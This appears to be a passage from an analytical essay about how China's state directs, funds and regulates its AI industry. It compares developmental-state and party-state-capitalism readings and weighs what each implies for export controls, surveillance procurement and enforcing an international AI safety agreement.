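China has no pilot agency, and the contest among four agencies over AI supports this view. Local governments drove much of the country's growth, especially in the early decades of reform, and few scholars would call its bureaucracy either embedded or autonomous in Evans's sense. Central direction is strongest in computing, where the National Development and Reform Commission launched a programme called Eastern Data, Western Computing in 2022. The programme, with eight planned hubs, sends computing work from coastal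 cities to data centres in western provinces, where land and power are cheap. American Affairs credits central planning with making provinces such as Guizhou specialise, but also argues that provinces found their roles without instructions, because of their natural resources. Both explanations may be partly right, since Guizhou began promoting big data years before 2022 and the commission then built on that effort. Planning where data centres go is still a much smaller job than MITI had.

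The second reason is state ownership. Beijing kept the largest firms in strategic sectors, and state banks lent to them more readily than to private companies that made better use of the money. AI is an exception, since ten of the 15 AI national champions had no state equity in 2024. On ownership alone, the industry looks closer to Japan or Korea than to China's oil or telecoms sectors. But Pearson and colleagues think the Chinese state now values control more than ownership. Private firms supply most of the technology for its surveillance system, where one might expect a state-capitalist government to rely on companies it owns. Low state equity is therefore weaker evidence of independence in China than it would be in Korea.

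Pearson and colleagues also point to China's home market. Most developmental states had small home markets and restricted foreign investment. China had a huge market and let foreign companies in, and the competition pushed local firms to improve. China's AI industry has the same huge market but is much less open, since US export controls block the best chips and foreign investors have largely withdrawn from Chinese venture capital. *China's Approach to AI* (Yu, 2026) describes how the state shelters Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers with procurement mandates, tax breaks and informal guidance to state-linked data centres to move away from Nvidia. Japan and Korea sheltered young industries in much the same way, but Korea tied its support to exports, whereas Chinese chipmakers have guaranteed customers at home.

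Companies that develop models, by contrast, compete hard on price. In May 2024, Lin recounts, ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent cut their own prices within days. Foreign competitors once put this kind of pressure on Chinese manufacturers, but in AI it comes mostly from other Chinese companies.

The last reason is political. The developmental states grew out of anticommunist efforts, which gave their rulers a threat to mobilise against and access to the markets of Western allies. China has a Leninist bureaucracy under a single party that reaches into every important organisation. This organisational difference is not decisive, because Taiwan's ruling Nationalist Party had copied its structure from the Soviet Communists in the 1920s. China's AI planners also now face an outside threat in US export controls. But the Cold War gave Taiwan better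 access to Western markets and technology, while the present rivalry is cutting China off from both.

### Party-state capitalism

Pearson and colleagues instead propose the term "party-state capitalism" for a variant of state capitalism in which Communist Party control and risk management take priority over growth. They date the shift to the late 2000s, when the global financial crisis cast doubt on China's reliance on exports. In their view, the party was reacting to perceived threats, some of which arose before Xi took power in 2012. Small firms and most ordinary manufacturers have felt the change much less than large technology companies.

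The party has several ways to gain influence inside private companies. Its constitution has long required a party cell in any organisation with more than three party members, though many cells in private firms did little. By the party's count, 1.88 million non-state firms, over 73% of the total, had a cell at the end of 2017. In 2018, the securities regulator made cells compulsory for companies listed on mainland exchanges. The state also uses golden shares. In 2021, a state internet fund bought a 1% stake in ByteDance, now one of China's leading AI developers, and took a seat on its board.

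China's treatment of Ant Group, which owns the payment service Alipay, is a good example of the state putting control before growth. In November 2020, the government abruptly blocked Ant's $39 billion share sale and forced the company to restructure. Officials cited antitrust concerns and risks to consumers, and almost any government might worry about a lender that large. But a state that put growth first would normally welcome one of its most successful companies raising so much money.

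In AI, there is evidence for both labels. The AI+ policy is mostly about adoption, and state funds invest heavily in private start-ups. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places AI in a longer history in which China has treated science as a means of both development and state-building, two aims that the labels separate more neatly than Chinese leaders do. But officials also worry about losing control of the technology. In July 2026, while Xi was promoting Chinese open-source models at a conference in Shanghai, regulators were reportedly discussing whether to restrict foreign access to the most advanced ones (Tan, 2026, *China wants the world to use its AI*). Such a restriction would give up customers and influence abroad to keep control.

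The theory's weak point is how little anyone knows about what party cells and state directors do. Pearson and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell how much the party intervenes in companies' decisions. Cells and board seats are easy to count, but a company that never defies the party may be obeying it or may just share its goals. If control matters more than ownership and nobody can observe the control, the theory is hard to test.

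### Small developmental states and a stronger centre

One reply to the objection that China lacks a pilot agency is that it has many small ones, an argument that draws on the political scientist Jean Oi's work on rural industry. In the early 1980s, fiscal reforms let local governments control the revenue they raised. Officials responded by running local firms like divisions of one diversified corporation, moving profits and risks between them. Output from township and village enterprises, most of which local governments owned, grew by an average of 30% a year during the decade.

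Some cities treat AI in a similar way, although they mostly don't own the companies. Hangzhou, home to Alibaba, DeepSeek and Unitree, has a voucher programme worth 10 billion yuan over four years. It pays developers 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million yuan for products that factories can use. In 2017, the provincial government founded the research institute Zhejiang Lab with Zhejiang University and Alibaba, which gives officials the close ties to business that Evans thought necessary. Hefei, the capital of Anhui, helped finance the memory chipmaker ChangXin, which listed in July 2026 and became the most valuable company on China's mainland exchanges.

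A city lacks the Korean government's power to discipline firms. If Hangzhou cuts off an AI company, the company can ask Shenzhen or Chengdu for a better offer. Competition between cities leads them to offer generous terms, but it also makes it hard for any one city to demand much in return. Generous terms also attract impostors. Zeng cites a Deloitte report according to which at least 90% of China's AI companies were fake. That figure must depend on a very strict definition of AI, but companies in other Chinese high-tech industries have also posed as innovators to collect subsidies.

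Semiconductors and electric vehicles, which the state has backed for longer than AI, suggest that China partly fits the developmental state model. Compared with those of other emerging economies, its bureaucracy has become good at promoting innovation. But short-termism, limited monitoring and weak discipline over business still set China apart from the earlier developmental states. The results in chips have been disappointing. *China's AI Development Trajectory* (Bartley, 2025) contrasts the goal of 70% self-sufficiency by 2025 with estimates of about 30% in 2024.

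Bartley sees this failure as the reason Beijing is taking power back. Local experiments worked well as long as companies could buy abroad whatever China didn't make, but local subsidies couldn't fill the gap once the United States restricted exports of advanced chips. Bartley argues that since 2022 the central government has tightened its control over technologies it considers vital to security, including AI and chips, while local governments keep their freedom in sectors where growth and market incentives dominate. The resulting system combines central command with local bargaining.

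Bartley's evidence is mostly official documents that call for coordination, along with Xi's July 2025 criticism of local investment, which suggests that Beijing wasn't getting the coordination it wanted. Three years after the supposed tightening began, provinces were still crowding into the same industries, and cities continue to outbid each other with vouchers. Beijing has probably gained more control over chips and the location of data centres than over which AI companies local governments support.

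Yu calls this mixture "managed pluralism" and explains it with an official slogan that the government builds the stage and enterprises put on the show. The stage consists of energy, computing power, chips and trained people, which companies use to compete with one another. For example, planners site wind and solar bases alongside clusters of data centres so that the servers have power nearby. Yu's account helps explain how DeepSeek and Moonshot AI could succeed without being on the science ministry's list of champions. It is less useful for distinguishing China from other countries, since many governments build power lines, train engineers and let companies compete. Pearson and colleagues say more about the state's power to stop companies, which Ant's founders ran into.

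### Facts and definitions

Much of this dispute is about definitions rather than facts. None of these writers claims that China has a national MITI for AI, or that the state owns most of its AI companies. Dozens of ambitious cities can add up to a developmental state only if the definition doesn't require a national pilot agency. Private ownership counts against calling China state capitalist if the term means state ownership, but not if it means state control. Bartley and Yu avoid the choice by describing mixtures, which is reasonable, but most countries are mixtures, and even Taiwan was one.

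Zeng and Bartley disagree about how far Beijing can stop the provinces from doing what they want, a question that evidence could settle. Investment figures for each province from before and after Xi's warning would show whether the provinces have begun to specialise. Global Times reports that they have, with Anhui concentrating on chips and Hubei on optical equipment, but it is a state newspaper describing official policy, and both provinces were already strong in those fields.

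The claim that control comes before growth is also empirical, and it is harder to test in AI than in payments or e-commerce. Beijing wants AI companies to serve both growth and security. As long as these aims are compatible, a developmental state and a party-state would act in much the same way, funding the companies, protecting them from foreign rivals and urging everyone to use their products. Their behavior would differ only when the aims conflicted, for example if regulators decided to bar foreign customers from the best Chinese AI models.

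## What does the answer change for AI governance?

Growth and control are most likely to conflict in regulation. The Chinese government both promotes and regulates AI companies, often through the same offices, and an office with a growth target has a reason to regulate leniently. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, which is responsible for the AI industry's growth, also led the ten agencies that issued trial rules for AI ethics reviews in April 2026, according to Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*. The National Development and Reform Commission, which plans data centres and helped launch a national venture capital fund, co-signed China's main regulation on generative AI.

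### The timetable for AI law

The 2017 plan set target dates for law as well as for output. In DigiChina's translation, the State Council wanted ethical norms and regulations in some areas by 2020. It wanted a first set of AI laws and regulations, and the ability to assess and control AI's security risks, by 2025, and a more comprehensive system by 2030.

China partly missed the plan's first deadline. An expert committee on AI governance first met in 2019, but the first regulation on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and similar media, followed in January 2023, and rules on generative AI in August 2023. By the end of 2025 China had roughly what the plan called for, although almost all of its "laws and regulations" were regulations.

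China still has no general AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* reports that the legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for both 2025 and 2026 but has published no official draft. The legislature did add an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article requires the state to support AI innovation and strengthen ethical governance and security supervision, but gives companies no detailed duties.

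Ministries and regulators have been much more active. China Daily's *AI focus shifts to application and regulation* (2026) quotes an official who counted around 20 AI-related regulations since June 2025. This count is a poor measure of strictness because ministries have also been writing guidelines for using more AI in their sectors. But some of the new rules do constrain companies. In July 2026, regulators introduced measures on AI ethics, software agents and human-like AI. In *China's new AI rules*, Zhao describes these measures as a move from broad principles to detailed requirements. Some major platforms suspended their role-play characters while they reviewed the requirements, according to IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*.

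### Tightening and loosening since 2017

A July 2025 study by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, proposes that Chinese leaders treat technology as a source of growth and leave companies alone when they feel technologically behind, but reassert control when they feel strong. The study divides the years since 2017 into four periods.

| Period | Growth and confidence | Regulation |
|---|---|---|
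| 2017 to early 2020 | Growth of about 6.5% a year; China sees itself as catching up | Very little |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Growth of 8.4% in 2021; Chinese firms dominate facial recognition | Crackdown on technology companies; rules on algorithms and deepfakes |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; ChatGPT reveals a gap | Softer rules on generative AI; general AI law delayed |
| Since early 2025 | Weak economy; DeepSeek restores confidence | Signs of tighter control, alongside a push for adoption |

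The study treats growth and confidence as having moved together until 2025, but that isn't quite right for the first period, when regulation was light even though the economy was growing well. Confidence fits the pattern better than growth does. Regulation may also have been light in the early years simply because the technology was new and nobody had written rules for it yet, as the study mentions. The crackdown of 2020 to 2022 hit ride-hailing, e-commerce and private tutoring, so confidence about AI can't have been its main cause.

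The shift in late 2022 is stronger evidence. Regulators issued the deepfake rules on 25 November, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By the following July they had softened their next set of rules considerably. The main changes were the arrival of ChatGPT, new US chip controls and a much worse economy.

### What each reading predicts

If China is a developmental state, we should expect its regulators to treat growth as the goal and companies as partners. They would consult companies, drop requirements that slow them down, and wait until the industry has caught up before regulating it strictly. Under party-state capitalism, officials might bargain over costs, but they would not give up political control or security, even at an economic loss. If local governments hold most of the power, where a company operates matters more than what the rules are. Enforcement would be uneven, and cities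 would protect the companies they have invested in.

Most rules fit more than one of these descriptions. The most useful evidence is what officials refused to give up when companies objected.

### The generative AI rules of 2023

In April 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China published a draft that would have required developers to ensure the "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of all their training data and outputs. No developer could have met this standard, because large language models learn from enormous amounts of text, much of it wrong. Chinese scholars held roundtables and proposed specific revisions. Baidu, which had just released its chatbot to a limited number of users, quietly lobbied for similar changes.

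The final version came out three months later and adopted many of the suggestions. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* explains that the rules cover only services offered "to the public", which exempts research and tools that organisations build for their own use. The drafters also added a law on scientific progress to the rules' legal basis. *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024) argues that rules like these mainly help the industry, by conveying information and coordinating the people involved, and offer the public little protection. This is close to what a developmental state would do.

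Officials kept control of political content. Carnegie Endowment (2023) identifies information control as a central goal of all three main AI regulations. Carnegie Endowment (2024) traces how mid-level officials, academics, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies shaped the details of the first two, but finds that the party's long-standing concern about online content first prompted these regulations. The Cyberspace Administration has since audited language models, focusing heavily on their answers to politically sensitive questions.

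The July 2025 Carnegie study suggests that the party may not have given up much control, even though growth seems to have taken priority over everything except censorship. A chatbot's stray remark about Tiananmen reaches one user, not the millions who see a viral post. If officials came to see chatbots as less dangerous than social media, they could relax the rules without putting growth first. The censorship checks also did little to hold the industry back. Developers filed 238 generative AI services with the regulator in 2024, up from 64 in 2023. The 2023 rules are evidence against the idea that Beijing always regulates by command, but they don't show what it would do if growth seriously threatened political control.

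### Local governments as regulators

Cheng and Lim argue that local governments regulate AI companies largely by paying them. Shenzhen, for example, offers up to 500 million yuan a year for developing and training AI models. A company that wants the money has to work on the city's priorities, which are usually a version of Beijing's.

Local officials also decide how strictly to apply national rules, or whether to wait for them. In 2022, Wuhan became one of the first cities to license fully driverless taxis, before China had national legislation on who is liable when one crashes. Baidu had more than 400 driverless taxis in the city by 2024, and one hit a pedestrian that year. Meituan, a delivery company, began drone deliveries in Shenzhen in 2021 and got approval from the national aviation regulator in 2023. JD.com tested delivery drones in Shaanxi with the province's permission in 2017, and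 a year later the aviation regulator chose it to lead an official pilot.

These cases fit the third prediction well, though uneven enforcement need not mean that Beijing has lost control. The aviation regulator approved both drone schemes once they were running, and China's central government has long let provinces try policies before adopting them nationally. The cases also involve vehicles and aircraft, which need local roads and permits. By contrast, a chatbot launched in Hangzhou is available throughout China, and a national agency registers it.

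Companies also help write the rules. Robin Li of Baidu used his seat on the national advisory body to propose policies for self-driving vehicles, a field Baidu works in, and Pony Ma of Tencent has submitted more than 50 proposals to the legislature. SenseTime, iFlytek, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei have all sat on bodies that draft national AI standards. These close ties fit Evans's model, but the model also needs officials who can refuse what companies ask for. Cheng and Lim cite research showing that companies spend more on entertainment and donations when a new local leader arrives, which suggests that some of these ties are for buying favours.

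I don't expect payments to work as well for safety as for robots. A city can pay a company to build something the company already half wanted to build. Paying it to delay a profitable model would cost far more, and the city would also lose the growth that model would have brought.

### The export controls of October 2026

Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai reportedly took part in talks in July 2026 about limiting foreign access to China's best AI models. On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries jointly proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export control list (Ministry of Commerce, 2026, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号*). Of these, 23 are AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

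Across all fields on the list, the ministries would ban the export of 14 technologies and require a licence for the other 26. The bans would cover AI that writes and mutates malicious code, models trained on key sensitive national data, and agents that serve defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AI that helps find software vulnerabilities would need a licence.

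The controls would not cover most of the business that Chinese AI companies do abroad. In iFeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson says that a company exports technology if it installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers, but not if it lets foreigners use the model through an app, a website or a programming interface. Open-source releases would get a nearly automatic licence, and technology that is already public would need none. The spokesperson added that the ministries had consulted major companies before publishing the draft.

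This looks like the bargaining of a developmental state, and so does the rest of the list. The list includes 12 technologies for making solar panels, an industry China dominates. The ministry cites the panels' growing use in defence and aerospace, but China also has an obvious commercial reason to stop competitors from learning how to make them.

The powers that the ministries gave themselves fit party-state capitalism better. Companies had to start registering exports of the listed technologies on the day of the announcement, a month before the public consultation was due to close. They must also register when a technology's owner or controller becomes a foreign entity, so officials will hear about foreign takeovers. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) says Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of open models, though it is not doing so. Two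 months earlier, Webster's *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) pointed out that Xi called for openness and control in the same speech, and that the government insists on both.

By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Their speed is weak evidence against the view that companies can ignore the central government. But registering required little of them, and it would be a much harder test if the government refused to license a valuable model.

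### The state as a customer

The government also buys AI, some of it for political control. The 2017 plan called for AI that could grasp "group cognition and psychological changes" in time to help maintain social stability. If such purchases also make companies more innovative, growth and control support each other, and regulators have less reason to restrain either.

Martin Beraja and colleagues made this argument in *AI-tocracy*, a 2023 paper on facial recognition in China that linked government contracts to what AI companies later produced. In Cheng and Lim's summary, companies that won politically motivated public security contracts became more innovative, in both commercial and government products, than companies working outside public security. The proposed explanation is that police forces have huge collections of faces and video, and a company that trains its algorithms on them can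 use what it learns to build better products for shops and banks.

Cheng and Lim object that contracts forbid this. When a railway police department in Nanjing bought a facial recognition system from Yitu, the contract required the company to hand over the custom source code, documents and development tools without keeping copies. Yitu also had to return the data and delete it from its systems. Huawei's contract to provide cloud services to Sichuan's government sets a penalty of 30% of the contract's value for failing to return or destroy data. Cheng and Lim think companies innovate after winning contracts because the government pays them to adapt their products to its needs. For training data, companies can use public datasets, data they already own and synthetic data, such as computer-generated faces.

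Two contracts are a small sample, and the Huawei one is not for facial recognition. Contracts also show what a company is allowed to do, which can differ from what it does, and Cheng and Lim accept that informal data sharing could exist. Their objection weakens the data-sharing explanation more than the link between political control and innovation. If police money pays for innovation, political control still helps the industry, whether or not the police share data.

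Surveillance does little to distinguish between the developmental and party-state readings, because both predict that the state will keep buying surveillance technology. The state's role as a buyer also makes strict limits on police use of AI unlikely, since the government would be restricting itself.

### Could Beijing enforce an AI agreement?

If China and the United States agreed to a safety standard for advanced AI, or to a pause in training more powerful models, Beijing would have to make Chinese developers comply. The evidence on whether it could is mixed.

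If Zeng is right about how much of the 2017 plan began with the provinces, outsiders probably overrate Beijing's capacity to coordinate. A city that has paid for a data centre and invested in a model developer would have a strong reason to overlook a training run that broke an agreement.

There is equally real evidence that the central government can control private companies. Beijing stopped Ant's share sale at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and wrecked a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions. The July 2025 Carnegie study describes reports of tight supervision at DeepSeek, where provincial officials screen potential investors and some employees have handed in their passports. Authorities have also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

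These two bodies of evidence concern different abilities. Beijing is not very good at coordinating 31 provinces so that they specialise in different industries. Stopping a handful of companies from doing something is easier, and Beijing has done it repeatedly. A pause on the largest training runs would mostly require restraining a handful of Chinese companies, because few have enough chips for such runs and few sites can house them. A detailed safety standard for every developer would require much more coordination. Neither ability would help with open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

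A government that can enforce an agreement also has to want to. Holding passports at DeepSeek protects secrets, and the Ant case protected the financial system and the party's authority. No known intervention has made a Chinese company slow down because its AI was too capable. A developmental state would probably resist a pause that slowed its growth, unless its rivals paused too. A party-state might be more willing, since an AI system that nobody controls would threaten the party as well, but it would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into its data centres. A government that can make companies comply could also help them cheat, so other countries would need ways to check compliance.

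There are some signs that China is interested in cooperating on AI safety. Around the time of DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025, 16 Chinese companies announced safety commitments similar to those companies worldwide had made in Seoul. A Chinese counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes followed within weeks. Talks with the United States in Geneva in 2024 had stalled, partly because China sent diplomats while the United States sent technical experts. But in September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). They had already agreed to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

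The answer matters for governments that cite China's plan as a reason to race. If Zeng is right, the plan is weak evidence of a unified national drive, and its targets are a poor guide to what Chinese companies will do. That weakens one argument for racing, though Chinese models are only months behind American ones regardless of the plan. An agreement with China would also be harder to rely on, because Beijing would have less control over its companies. If Beijing does firmly control them, governments should take both the plan and the possibility of an agreement more seriously.

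Someone who argues that China is a disciplined state racing for supremacy can't also argue that Beijing would be unable to hold its companies to an agreement. They could still argue that Beijing wouldn't want to, but that depends on what Chinese leaders would accept in return for a pause. A plan from 2017 is poor evidence of that, and negotiators could learn more by making an offer.
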